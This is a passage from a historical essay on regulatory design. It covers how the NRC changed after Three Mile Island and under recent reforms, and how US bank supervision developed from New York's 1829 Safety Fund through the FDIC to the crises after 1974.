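Most of the commissioners disliked the plan. In the *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, the chairman gave Congress the commission's formal view that the plan would "worsen, rather than improve" the agency's organisation, but said he disagreed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed with him. GAO's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* describes the NRC's first five years as complacent and favours a stronger chairman if the commission were kept.

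According to the NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission on the Accident* (1989), four of the five commissioners serving in 1979 opposed having a single administrator, but by 1989 three of the five supported it with qualifications. The Senate passed a bill in 1988, but the House did not act on it. An independent committee that Carter had set up to monitor the NRC's progress lasted only until it reported in July 1981.

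In *TMI Lessons*, a critic's account, Devanney points out that the Kemeny commission repeatedly used the word "fundamental" but recommended changes that were not very fundamental, such as a new organisation chart and a shared office building. He has a point, because even if Congress had adopted the proposed single administrator, the same agency would still have licensed each plant separately. The commissioners would probably have replied that they cared most about attitudes, which no statute can change by itself.

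### What changed at the plants

The accident had a much greater effect on the rules within the existing system, starting with operator training. Before 1979, operators needed no minimum education, and a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass the NRC's exam if their average mark was high enough. Operators did part of their training on Babcock & Wilcox's simulator, which could not reproduce the conditions of the accident. Afterwards, the NRC raised the pass mark and required every utility to have a simulator, and training focused much more on diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

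Emergency planning had been weaker still. The NRC's rules concentrated on a "low population zone" around each plant. At Three Mile Island this zone extended only two miles, but during the accident officials considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away. Nearby towns had almost no detailed plans. In 1980 the NRC made an adequate state and local emergency plan, previously a side issue in licensing, a condition of an operating licence. By 1989 utilities were holding exercises with state and local officials every two years.

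The use of resident inspectors, who work permanently at a plant, came partly from a plan that predated the accident. A newspaper report from April 1979, *Carter pledges full investigation*, noted that the NRC had them at fewer than half of the operating reactors, and that more than two years earlier Carter had proposed covering them all. Three Mile Island had no full-time federal inspector. The principal inspector assigned to the reactor had recently finished an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. Carter told the NRC to speed up the programme, and by 1989 every site had resident inspectors.

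The most original result was a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities formed it within nine months, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group. INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant every couple of years and give its managers a confidential grade from 1 to 5. The utilities' own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO also came to accredit training programmes under NRC monitoring, although the Kemeny commission had wanted the government to do the accrediting.

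INPO's plant evaluations were closer to bank examination than to anything the NRC did in 1979. The utilities had a strong reason to police one another. The accident cost the owner an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion, most of it for replacement power, and the Kemeny commission warned that the whole industry would lose the public's confidence if it did not change. But INPO depends on pressure from other utilities, and only the NRC can shut down a plant. INPO also keeps its grades secret, so outsiders have trouble judging how well it works.

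The NRC also set up an office in 1979 to study reports from operating plants. The General Accounting Office had criticised the agency the year before for having no systematic way to do this. A working system might have caught the Davis-Besse warning.

*Three Mile Island* (2004), a history by Walker, then the NRC's historian, calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. That is fair for the content of the rules, meaning the standards a plant has to meet, but the four features of the regime's form changed much less. Officials still reviewed one plant at a time, in two steps, and the same five-member commission could refuse a licence or order a shutdown. Officials now also reviewed local emergency plans, and resident inspectors made the reviews after licensing more continuous. INPO is a clear case of layering.

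The biggest change in timing came ten years later, with the combined licence. The Kemeny commission had recommended combining the two hearings where possible. Utilities also wanted this because it would make licensing more predictable, so the accident was only part of the reason for the change.

As with the drug laws, the accident gave force to several proposals that officials already had. The NRC had considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but industry opposition had delayed them. The main exceptions among the changes are INPO and the chairman's emergency powers, which are hard to trace to anything before March 1979.

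### The complaint that the NRC blocks reactors

Reactor builders, by contrast, concluded from the years after the accident that the NRC adds cost and delay to a technology that has harmed very few people, and opponents of an NRC for AI now cite that record. In 1979 the United States had 72 operating reactors and 92 more with construction permits. Utilities had to bring both groups up to the new requirements, sometimes by rebuilding what they had just built, and they cancelled many of the unfinished plants.

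The accident and the new rules cannot explain the whole decline. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors by 1978, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. The two newest reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, also suggest that licensing is not always the main obstacle. The NRC took about four years to review their combined licence, and the builders then took more than a decade to finish the reactors. Critics can answer that a four-year review is much harder for a small company with a new design than for a large utility, and that nobody counts the applications that companies never file.

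By the 2020s the critics had support from both parties. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also cut the fees charged to developers of advanced reactors. The new duty is milder than the AEC's old duty to promote the industry, but this was the first time since 1974 that Congress had moved the agency's stated purpose in that direction.

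### Executive Order 14300 and the separation of 1974

President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. It ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, set deadlines for licensing decisions, and told the agency to cut its advisory committee to the legal minimum. It also required a fast route for reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Departments had already tested. No accident prompted the order, and it affects how reactors are licensed more than anything Carter did after Three Mile Island.

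By December 2026 the NRC had finished some of the pieces and was still working on the largest.

- Hearings: under a rule published on 3 November, contested cases follow one of three tracks with strict completion dates. The track for most new reactors usually goes with an 18-month schedule. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC dropped proposals to limit representation by people who are not lawyers and to make objectors argue the merits before it accepted their case.
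- Tested designs: a rule that the NRC finalised in October lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run by the Energy Department or the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that applicants must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety.
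- Outside advice: a rule published on 17 November limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviews that the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" issues. It is due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.
- The main licensing and oversight rules: the NRC proposed an overhaul in September and has not yet made it final.

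The rule on outside advice reverses part of the response to Three Mile Island. The Kemeny commission wanted the committee to be able to start rulemakings itself. The NRC did not go that far, but in 1981 it allowed the committee to recommend new rules and promised to reply in writing within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the new rule withdraws this power, ends the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research, and excludes emergency planning outside the plant from its reviews. The Kemeny commission also thought that the committee should not have to review every application, so reducing its workload does not in itself go against the commission's 1979 recommendations.

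The 1974 separation is intact on paper, since the NRC is still a separate agency with its own commissioners and Congress has not given it back the job of promoting reactors. But Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as telling the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the outlook the 1974 Act was supposed to remove. The president's dismissal of a commissioner in 2025 also makes it riskier for the others to resist. The Kemeny commission would also have let a president dismiss the head of the agency, but it expected that power to make the regulator stricter.

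The rule on tested designs bears most directly on the split. The NRC got its own research office so that it would not have to depend on the promoter's experts, and the Energy Department, as ERDA's successor, is now the promoter. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the NRC that the new rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, and some pointed out that military data might be classified. The NRC replied, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, that the rule delegates none of the agency's functions and changes no safety requirement. A regulator can properly use a promoter's data. The FDA approves drugs based on trials that the makers run, which works as long as the agency has people who can find the flaws in those trials.

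The NRC may be short of such people. FedScoop reports that staff are leaving faster than normal and that the White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows.

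## Banking panics and the building of federal supervision, 1829 to 1935

Bank supervision is much older than drug approval or reactor licensing. New York began sending officials to examine its banks in 1829, and the federal government has examined banks since the Civil War. Both practices predate the crises usually credited with creating the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which were the Panic of 1907 and the bank failures of the early 1930s. The idea that crises led to supervision fits other countries better. According to Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, most other developed countries set up formal supervision only after the banking crises of the 1930s, though Sweden did so in 1909 and Japan in 1916.

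### How a run starts and spreads

A bank owes its depositors money that they can withdraw at any time, but it has lent most of that money to borrowers who will repay it over months or years. This works as long as only a few depositors want cash on the same day. A run begins when many of them doubt the bank at once. The bank pays people in full, in the order they arrive, until its cash is gone, so anyone who waits may have to share whatever is left. Even a depositor who believes the bank is sound has a reason to hurry if others do.

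A run can therefore ruin a bank whose loans are good. Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits and $10 million of its shareholders' money, and holds $15 million in cash and $95 million in loans. If depositors withdraw $40 million, the bank has to raise $25 million by selling loans. In a hurried sale it might get 70 cents on the dollar, so it has to sell about $36 million of loans and loses nearly $11 million, more than its shareholders put in. The run has turned a bank that was only illiquid (short of cash) into one that is insolvent (its debts exceed its assets).

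One bank failure leads to others partly because depositors cannot easily tell whether their own bank made the same mistakes. Failures also spread because banks held deposits in each other. In the nineteenth century, country banks kept part of their reserves in big-city banks, mainly in New York, which lent the money to stock-market investors. When country banks demanded their cash during a panic, they strained the New York banks and the stock market together. The FDIC's history of its founding reports that in late 1930, banks that needed cash stopped lending and sold assets, which left less cash in their communities and lowered the prices of assets other banks were trying to sell.

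Runs also became more dangerous as people did more of their business with deposits. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) report in *Private Finance, Public Power* that Americans had $1.70 in deposits for every dollar of currency in 1867, $5 in 1890 and more than $10 by 1914. In a general panic, most depositors could not have exchanged their deposits for currency because there was too little of it.

### New York's Safety Fund

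Early American banks made loans by issuing their own paper notes, which they promised to exchange for gold or silver. If a bank failed, anyone holding its notes lost money, even if they had never dealt with the bank. A wave of failures around 1814 started a long argument about reform. In 1829 New York adopted a plan by Joshua Forman, a Syracuse businessman, who took the idea from Canton, where the merchants with the right to trade with foreigners were liable for one another's debts. Forman thought that banks with the exclusive right to issue paper money should be liable for one another's debts too.

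The FDIC's *Antecedents of Federal Deposit Insurance* describes how the scheme, known as the Safety Fund, worked. Each bank paid half a per cent of its capital every year until it had paid 3 per cent, and the fund repaid the creditors of banks that failed. Three commissioners, one chosen by the governor and two by the banks, examined every bank three times a year. Any three banks could ask for an extra examination. If the commissioners found that a bank was insolvent or had broken the law, they could ask a court to stop it from operating. Insurance and examination belonged together because each bank now had to help pay for the others' failures.

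The first serious test of the fund led to less supervision. Eleven banks failed within three years in the early 1840s, and the state had to sell bonds to pay the claims. The legislature responded in 1842 by limiting the insurance to banknotes, and from 1843 officials examined a bank only if they suspected it was insolvent or had filed a false report. Critics in the legislature argued that honest bankers did not need examiners and that dishonest ones could outwit them.

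Five more states set up similar schemes between 1831 and 1858, with very different results. Michigan's covered the free banks whose owners hauled silver from vault to vault ahead of the examiners. It collected about $3,000 from the banks and ended nearly $1.2 million short. In Indiana the banks had to cover each other's losses directly, and a board made up largely of their own representatives could close any of them without appeal. None failed in thirty years. The FDIC credits the quality of supervision, which is plausible because the people choosing the supervisors would have paid for poor supervision. But Indiana's system was also small, and a board with that much power over rivals could be dangerous in a larger one.

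### A supervisor to help finance a war

The federal government did not regulate banks between 1836, when the charter of the Second Bank of the United States expired, and the Civil War. State-chartered banks issued their own notes, many of them backed by state bonds. The war drove down the value of those bonds, and a number of banks failed. The Union also needed to borrow heavily. Congress addressed both problems with the National Currency Act of 1863 and the National Bank Act of 1864, which allowed a bank with a new federal charter to issue notes only if it bought U.S. government bonds to back them. This gave the public a uniform currency and provided buyers for the Treasury's debt. In 1865 Congress put a 10 per cent tax on state banks' notes, and by 1870 the country had 1,612 national banks and only 325 state banks.

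The 1863 law also created the Comptroller of the Currency, named for the notes he was supposed to protect. He chartered national banks, appointed examiners and could close insolvent banks. The law gave examiners very little guidance on what to look for. White (2011) writes in *To Establish a More Effective Supervision of Banking* that the Comptroller had to examine each bank at least twice a year, but the 1864 Act, as Conti-Brown and Vanatta quote it, left the frequency to him. The first Comptroller, Hugh McCulloch, used these loose provisions to build a permanent corps of examiners.

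Examiners soon began reviewing much more than the currency. Comptroller Hiland Hulburd explained in 1869 that a bank's ability to redeem its notes depended on its reserves and the quality of its loans, so officials could not protect the notes without examining the loans. By the 1870s, few examiners' reports covered notes in any detail. This was the most important change in what federal supervisors reviewed, and it happened within a few years, without a panic or a new statute.

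The law relied on shareholders and the public as well as examiners. From 1869 national banks had to report their condition five times a year, three of them on dates the Comptroller announced only afterwards, and they paid $100 for each day a report was late. Under double liability, the Comptroller could also make a failed bank's shareholders pay up to the face value of their shares on top of what they had already lost. White thinks this made directors cautious. Between 1864 and 1913, owners voluntarily closed 2,373 national banks, while the authorities closed 501 as insolvent.

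### Why examiners have to keep coming back

A drug stays the same after testing, but a bank changes every day as it makes loans, takes deposits and hires people. A bank that deserved its charter in January can be insolvent by December without the public being able to tell. A loan that will never be repaid looks much like any other in the published accounts, especially if the bank keeps lending the borrower money to cover the interest. The losses can grow for years, then damage other banks within a few days.

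A review before a bank opens cannot catch problems that develop later. Written rules help, but a loan can meet every rule and still be bad. Regular examination lets officials compare a bank with its condition a year earlier and press its managers to act while it is still solvent. James Forgan, a Chicago bank president, said that a competent examiner could not judge every loan but could, after a series of examinations, form a remarkably accurate opinion of a bank's assets and managers.

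Nineteenth-century bank examination was often poor. In 1889 the Comptroller had 30 examiners for 3,239 banks. They earned a fixed fee per bank and paid their own travel costs, so they took the cheapest route, and bankers could guess where they would go next. A congressman told a House hearing in 1894 that when an examiner visited one bank in a chain under common control, its cashier would telegraph a warning to the others. Comptrollers repeatedly asked Congress to put examiners on salary, but Congress ignored them.

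Some examiners were also dishonest. Charles Callender, who covered Philadelphia and then New York, had a reputation for keeping weak banks open. After three of them failed in 1871, it came out that he had been extorting money from the banks he examined. The Comptroller then let the New York Clearinghouse, an association of the city's banks, choose Callender's successor. Bankers kept this informal control over some appointments well into the twentieth century.

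John Jay Knox, a later Comptroller, told Congress in 1881 that an examiner who spent a day or two at a bank could not unravel false entries that a cashier had been making for months. He thought the directors should watch the employees while the examiner watched the directors. When an examiner found problems, the Comptroller could write a critical letter or close the bank, but had almost no options in between.

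### The Panic of 1907 and the trust companies

White lists five major panics between the Civil War and the First World War, in 1873, 1884, 1890, 1893 and 1907. None of the first four produced a new federal agency. The Comptroller could not have stopped them, because stopping a panic requires lending cash to sound banks and he had none to lend. In 1873 the New York Clearinghouse supplied cash by pooling its members' reserves. The strongest banks resented paying for the others, and in later panics the members refused to pool their reserves again.

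By 1907 the weakest point in the system was the trust company. State governments chartered these firms, which managed property for customers and also did ordinary banking, often under lighter rules than banks. In New York State their assets grew from $396 million in 1897 to $1.4 billion in 1907, compared with $1.8 billion for the state's national banks that year. New York's superintendent of banking had been able to take over failing state banks since 1892, but he could not take over trust companies until 1907. Trust companies also could not become full members of the Clearinghouse.

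In October 1907 the Knickerbocker Trust Company, one of the largest in New York, asked the Clearinghouse for help and did not get it. Depositors ran on every trust company in the city, and the run spread to the banks. J. P. Morgan organised private loans and the Treasury put in public money, but White finds that the panic ended only when banks across the country stopped paying out deposits in cash.

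Congress set up a National Monetary Commission to study banking reform. O. M. W. Sprague's history of earlier crises, written for the commission, remains a standard source. In another of the commission's studies, Edwin Kemmerer counted eight major and 21 minor panics from reports in the financial press. The commission therefore had plenty of reason to see the panic of 1907 as the latest failure of a faulty system. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding that policy windows open more often after several events than after one.

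Reformers had at least three possible remedies. The Comptroller's report for 1907 proposed a central bank that would lend cash to any solvent bank against good security. Eight states, nearly all farming states in the West, set up deposit insurance between 1908 and 1917. A third option was to let banks open branches across the country, so that a bank in a wheat town did not depend entirely on wheat. White points out that Canada had no central bank until 1935 but did have national branching, and it avoided the frequent runs and panics of the United States. Small American banks feared the competition and blocked branching. The panic created pressure for reform, but the politics of small-town banking probably did more to determine which reform Congress chose.

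### What the Federal Reserve Act changed

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 set up regional Reserve Banks, overseen by a Board in Washington, to hold other banks' reserves and lend to them. National banks had to join, and state banks and trust companies could. The Act's full title lists establishing "a more effective supervision of banking in the United States" among its purposes.

The lending powers were a direct answer to the panics, but the supervisory clauses were mostly older ideas. Examiners got salaries, which Comptrollers had wanted for years, and the Fed could examine member banks itself or rely on the Comptroller's and the states' examiners. Lawrence Murray, whom Theodore Roosevelt had appointed as Comptroller after the panic, had asked Congress in 1908 for the power to be more than "a common scold". He had also reorganised his staff and told examiners to question directors about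 their own banks, which offended some directors. Murray helped to preserve his office. According to White, while the bill was pending there was some discussion of abolishing the office and giving its work to the Fed, but nothing came of it.

The Act did little about the firms that had set off the panic. Few state-chartered institutions wanted stricter rules, and by 1917 only 53 of more than 19,000 had joined the Fed. The number of state-chartered members reached 1,648 in 1922 and then fell. The states did more than Congress to correct this fault. New York gave its superintendent power to take over failing trust companies in 1907, and California began regular bank examinations in 1909. The Act's supervisory clauses are evidence against the strong version of the claim in this case.

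The new arrangement also caused trouble between the agencies over examination reports. Bankers held most of the seats on the boards of the regional Reserve Banks, so sending a bank's report there could let its competitors see it. A member of the Fed's Board insisted in 1914 that the directors should never see these reports. The Comptroller decided in 1915 that the Act permitted but did not require him to share reports with the Fed.

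### White's case that the Fed made supervision weaker

White argues that the national banking system supervised banks rather well before 1913, despite its panics. Examiners valued assets at market prices and closed insolvent banks promptly, published reports let the public judge the banks, and double liability frightened shareholders. Creditors of failed national banks lost about $44 million from 1865 to 1913, and on average they recovered roughly 77 per cent of what they were owed. He thinks the panics came from the ban on branches and the lack of a central bank, and were mostly shortages of cash at solvent banks.

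In his view, the Fed damaged this system in two ways. It gave banks a choice of supervisor, so each agency had a reason to be lenient, which White calls "competition in laxity". When the Comptroller asked for a sixth report in 1915, bankers complained loudly. Two years later Congress put the Fed in charge of report dates and set a minimum of three a year for the state banks that had joined it. After the combative Comptroller John Skelton Williams left office in 1921, the number of reports fell to five, then four, and in 1926 to three. None of the three was in October, the traditional month for panics. White does not know why. The Fed may have given way to the banks, or wanted to give troubled ones time to recover.

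The other problem was the Fed's lending. A failing bank that would once have closed could now borrow against its best loans at the Reserve Bank and stay open, leaving less for its depositors if it failed later. In August 1925, 593 banks had been borrowing for a year or more, 239 of them since 1920. The Fed estimated that about 80 per cent of the 259 national banks that had failed since 1920 were habitual borrowers. Owners also became less willing to close a bank early. From 1921 to 1929, 766 national banks suspended business and only 113 closed voluntarily, although 1,104 merged.

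White is persuasive about the incentives but less so about how much harm they did. Prices fell 22 per cent between 1920 and 1922, which made farmers' debts much harder to repay. Of the 5,411 banks that failed from 1921 to 1929, 4,645 were state banks, and most of these were outside the Fed, so any weakening of its supervision did not apply to them. Weak banks have the most need to borrow, so a high share of borrowers among the failures does not show that borrowing caused the failures. Of 457 banks that had been borrowing for more than a year in 1926, 41 suspended business in 1927 and another 24 closed voluntarily or merged, so most survived at least through 1927. The Comptroller had about twice as many examiners in 1923 as just before the Fed opened.

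White mentions a loss of $565 million from 1921 to 1929 in a passage about national banks, but the FDIC's table gives the same total for all commercial banks, so it cannot fairly be compared with the $44 million. The $44 million also leaves out most of the cost of a panic. Research that White cites found that between 1825 and 1914 output fell by 7.9 per cent on average in recessions with major panics and by 4.8 per cent in recessions without them. The Fed prevented panics in the 1920s, even in the severe recession of 1920–21, but it may also have made individual banks less careful.

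### The failures of 1930 to 1932

More than 600 banks a year failed during the 1920s. Most were small and rural, and many people thought the country was better off without them. But a wave of failures in late 1930 included the Bank of United States in New York, one of the largest banks in the country.

| Year | Banks suspended | Depositors' losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 659 | $77 million |
| 1930 | 1,350 | $237 million |
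| 1931 | 2,293 | $390 million |
| 1932 | 1,453 | $168 million |
| 1933 | 4,000 | $540 million |

These figures come from the FDIC, which says depositors lost more in 1931 than from 1921 through 1929 combined. Its table does not support this, since losses for those nine years total $565 million.

The Federal Reserve was created to lend cash in a crisis like this one, but it did little. Its officials blamed the failures on bad management, and most of the banks that failed in 1930 were not members. In September 1931 Britain stopped exchanging its currency for gold, and foreigners began withdrawing gold from New York. The New York Reserve Bank raised its interest rate to stop the withdrawals, but the Fed did not offset this by putting cash into the banks.

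Examiners did not close many of the weak banks either. Conti-Brown and Vanatta find that supervisors knew how bad things were but held back because closures would have hurt whole towns and embarrassed politicians. President Hoover's administration tried a private lending pool, which failed within weeks, and then the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender that had authorised almost $900 million for more than 4,000 banks by the end of 1932. In August 1932 Congress ordered it to publish the names of its borrowers. Depositors took a name on the list as a warning and ran on the bank, so other banks stopped applying. Disclosure had disciplined banks reasonably well in normal times, but it did harm in a panic.

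### The bank holiday of March 1933

Withdrawals resumed during the winter, and states began ordering their banks to close temporarily. By 4 March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt took office, every state had declared some kind of bank holiday. Roosevelt closed all the country's banks from 6 March. Three days later Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act after 40 minutes of debate in the House, where the chairman of the banking committee apparently had the only copy of the bill.

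Closing the banks stopped the run but gave nobody a reason to trust them. Under the Act, a bank that belonged to the Federal Reserve needed a licence from the Secretary of the Treasury to reopen. The Treasury wanted the Reserve Banks to approve each bank, but the Fed's Board objected to sharing the responsibility. They agreed that the Secretary would act on the advice of the local Reserve Bank, the chief national bank examiner and the Comptroller. State officials licensed nonmember banks. Member banks in the twelve Reserve Bank cities could reopen on 13 March, those in about 250 other cities the next day, and the rest afterwards.

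The officials could not examine thousands of banks in a week, so they worked day and night with information the Comptroller and the Fed had already collected to decide which banks could open, which needed help and which should stay shut. White counts 11,878 banks fit to reopen immediately, compared with 24,504 in business in July 1929. About 4,000 never reopened. For a short period every bank needed the government's consent to do business, so supervision worked much like approval. This was possible only because examiners had been visiting the banks for years.

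Conti-Brown and Vanatta see the 1933 bank holiday as the turning point in the history of supervision. Roosevelt staked his new presidency on the examiners' judgement, and by closing the weak banks his officials in effect vouched for the others. The public hoarded much less cash after the banks reopened. It is hard to say how much the examiners contributed, because the Emergency Banking Act also let the Fed issue more currency and lend it to member banks without much collateral, and let the Reconstruction Finance Corporation buy banks' shares. Depositors also had no way to check the examiners' decisions. Raymond Moley, one of Roosevelt's advisers, later wrote that the planners knew "how much of banking depended upon make-believe".

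### How deposit insurance finally passed

By 1933, members of Congress had proposed federal deposit insurance in some 150 bills dating back to 1886. Czechoslovakia had set up a national scheme a decade before 1933, according to Cato Institute commentary. Calomiris and White call the American proposal "long-dormant". The House had passed a version in 1932, but the Senate adjourned without acting on it.

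The eight state deposit insurance schemes had collapsed by early 1930, and critics expected a national one to do the same. They also said that insurance would remove the penalty for bad management, cost too much and intrude on private business. Roosevelt, his Treasury Secretary, William Woodin, and most of the large banks opposed it. The American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". The most powerful opponent in Congress was Senator Carter Glass of Virginia, who sponsored the Senate's banking bill. He wanted other reforms and accepted insurance in the bill because the public demanded it.

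Henry Steagall of Alabama, the chairman of the House banking committee, led the supporters of federal deposit insurance. Vice-President John Nance Garner had tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt to back it before the inauguration. In May 1933 the administration wanted to delay any scheme for a year, but Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan had an amendment to set up a temporary fund much sooner. Garner, who was presiding over the Senate's trial of a judge, suspended the trial, returned the Senate to ordinary session and signalled to Vandenberg, who offered the amendment. It passed easily.

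The bill nearly failed over the amendment, because House negotiators objected to an immediate fund and the Senate side threatened to remove insurance altogether. They compromised on 12 June. The Banking Act of 1933 created the FDIC and insured each depositor up to $2,500 from 1 January 1934. It also separated commercial banking from most dealing in securities.

The crisis clearly explains when federal deposit insurance was enacted and why it began with a temporary fund, which no earlier proposal had any reason to include. But its central feature went back to Forman's plan of 1829, in which banks paid into a fund that repaid depositors when one of them failed. That old proposal already dealt with the cause of the disaster, unlike Copeland's drug bill before the elixir deaths.

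The same Act ended double liability for shareholders in national banks. White considers this a grave mistake, because the shareholders who used to watch the managers now had less to lose, and insured depositors had little reason to watch them either. Examiners had to do more of the monitoring. Because market prices had collapsed, officials also began to value banks' loans and bonds at what they expected them to be worth after a recovery. This kept sound banks from being closed in a slump, but it also let officials keep insolvent ones open in the hope that they would recover.

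The Banking Act of 1935 made deposit insurance permanent and charged every insured bank a flat rate of one-twelfth of 1 per cent of its deposits. It also strengthened the Fed's Board in Washington and took the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller off it.

### Why there are three federal supervisors

The Panic of 1907 and the crisis of 1930 to 1933 each led Congress to add a federal bank supervisor without removing an existing one. In 1933, Glass's bill would have insured only Federal Reserve members, leaving the FDIC with no banks of its own to supervise, while Steagall's bill did not require membership. The final law let state banks outside the Fed get insurance immediately but required them to join later, a requirement Congress eventually dropped. The FDIC became the federal examiner for these banks because they had no other.

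| Supervisor | Created | Why Congress created it | Why it examines banks | Banks it mainly supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller of the Currency | 1863 | To finance the war and provide a national currency | It grants their charters | National banks |
| Federal Reserve | 1913 | To lend cash in a panic | It lends them money | State-chartered banks that have joined the Fed |
| FDIC | 1933 | To protect small depositors | It pays if they fail | Other insured state-chartered banks |

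The states also kept their own examiners. Reformers have tried to merge the federal agencies almost continuously since the New Deal. Conti-Brown and Vanatta attribute the reformers' failure partly to rivalry among the agencies and partly to the agencies' different reasons for examining banks. An agency that lends to banks wants to know whether their loans would make good collateral, while an insurer wants to know what would be left if a bank failed. *The Banker's Thumb* compares the resulting system to a panda's thumb, an enlarged wrist bone that evolution adapted to work as a thumb.

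The Comptroller, the Fed and the FDIC had different reasons for examining banks, but they could have shared one examination staff, much as supervisors pooled information during the bank holiday. Congress found it easier to add an agency than to take banks away from one that already had staff, allies and grateful clients. Having several supervisors also affected how strict supervision was, because a bank that disliked its federal supervisor could often get another by changing its charter or leaving the Fed.

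For decades, nobody knew how well the new system controlled risk. The Depression had removed most of the weak banks, and the survivors bought government bonds, then many more to finance the Second World War. White estimates that banks took until the late 1970s to return to riskier lending on a scale that tested the 1930s changes.

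## Banking crises since 1974

At least four crises since 1974 have tested the system of American bank supervision that Congress had built by 1935, whereas Three Mile Island was a single test of an existing regulator. After each banking crisis, the same few agencies had to explain what they had missed, and officials then added measures to prevent a repeat.

### Two failures and an international committee

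On 26 June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. They closed it at 4:30 p.m. German time, when it was 10:30 a.m. in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in marks that day and did not receive the dollars due in return. In October Franklin National Bank of New York collapsed after currency losses and allegations of fraud, in what was then the largest bank failure in US history.

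The *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, connects both failures to weak supervision of banks' international business. American examiners, as described earlier, had struggled to reach foreign branches. According to the *History*, the central bank governors of the leading industrial countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, and it first met in February 1975. Later that year it issued the Concordat, an agreement on how a bank's home country and the countries where it had branches should share its supervision.

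The Concordat addressed the supervisors' problem but left in place the gap of several hours between paying in one currency and receiving another, which had made Herstatt's failure so disruptive. Large banks did not set up a joint system to close most of that gap until 2002.

No legislature voted on the committee, and its agreements are not binding until national regulators adopt them. The most influential, the 1988 capital accord, followed the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their assets, with each asset weighted by its supposed risk. Capital is mainly the money shareholders have put in or left in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Loans to companies counted in full, most home mortgages at half their value, and government bonds of rich countries at zero.

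### The savings and loan collapse

Savings and loan associations took deposits and lent the money to home buyers, often at interest rates fixed for thirty years. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board had regulated them since 1932 and ran the fund that insured their deposits. It also had to promote them, a dual mandate like the one Congress had taken from the Atomic Energy Commission.

When interest rates soared around 1980, the associations had to pay more for deposits than their old mortgages earned. At market prices, the industry's debts exceeded its assets by about $100 billion, while the insurance fund held about $6 billion. The Bank Board could not afford to close the insolvent firms, so it left them open. It cut the minimum capital from 5 per cent to 3 per cent and accepted generous accounting, while Congress let the associations make new kinds of loans. Some recovered when rates fell, but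 others took big risks because their owners would keep any profits and the insurance fund would pay for the losses.

Some members of Congress also favored delay. In April 1987 five senators met the officials who were examining Lincoln Savings of California, whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for the senators. The government seized Lincoln two years later, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Over a thousand savings and loan associations failed between 1986 and 1995, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

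The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of August 1989 abolished the Bank Board and its bankrupt fund. It moved deposit insurance to the FDIC and supervision to a new Office of Thrift Supervision in the Treasury, and it required savings associations to hold at least as much capital as national banks. Abolishing the Bank Board addressed one cause of the disaster, since an agency that is supposed to help an industry has little reason to close it down. But the new office took over much of the old staff, as the NRC had done in 1975, and it depended on fees from firms that could switch to another regulator. Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007, three years before Congress abolished it.

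By 1991 commercial banks were also failing in large numbers, and the FDIC was running out of money. The FDIC Improvement Act of that December let the agency borrow $30 billion from the Treasury and attached conditions. The act wrote into law the timetable for on-site examinations described earlier and limited how long the Fed could keep lending to a failing bank, the practice White criticises in his account of the 1920s. It required the FDIC to deal with failed banks in the cheapest way, unless senior officials agreed that this would endanger the financial system. The most original condition, prompt corrective action, forced supervisors to act once a bank's capital fell below set levels.

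The economists George Benston and George Kaufman had proposed a scheme of this kind in 1988, so Congress again used an existing draft. But Benston and Kaufman had written theirs in response to the same crisis, after watching supervisors wait to act. The idea came from years of visible failure rather than from a single shock like the elixir deaths or thalidomide.

### How falling capital forces a supervisor to act

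The 1991 law sorts banks into five categories based on their capital. Congress set the threshold for the lowest category and left the others to regulators, who last revised them substantially for 2015. Three of the ratios that determine a bank's category compare a type of capital with risk-weighted assets. The types are common equity, which is roughly the shareholders' money; Tier 1 capital, which adds some preferred shares; and total capital, which also adds items such as long-term debt that ranks behind depositors. A fourth, the leverage ratio, compares Tier 1 capital with all assets, unweighted.

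| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
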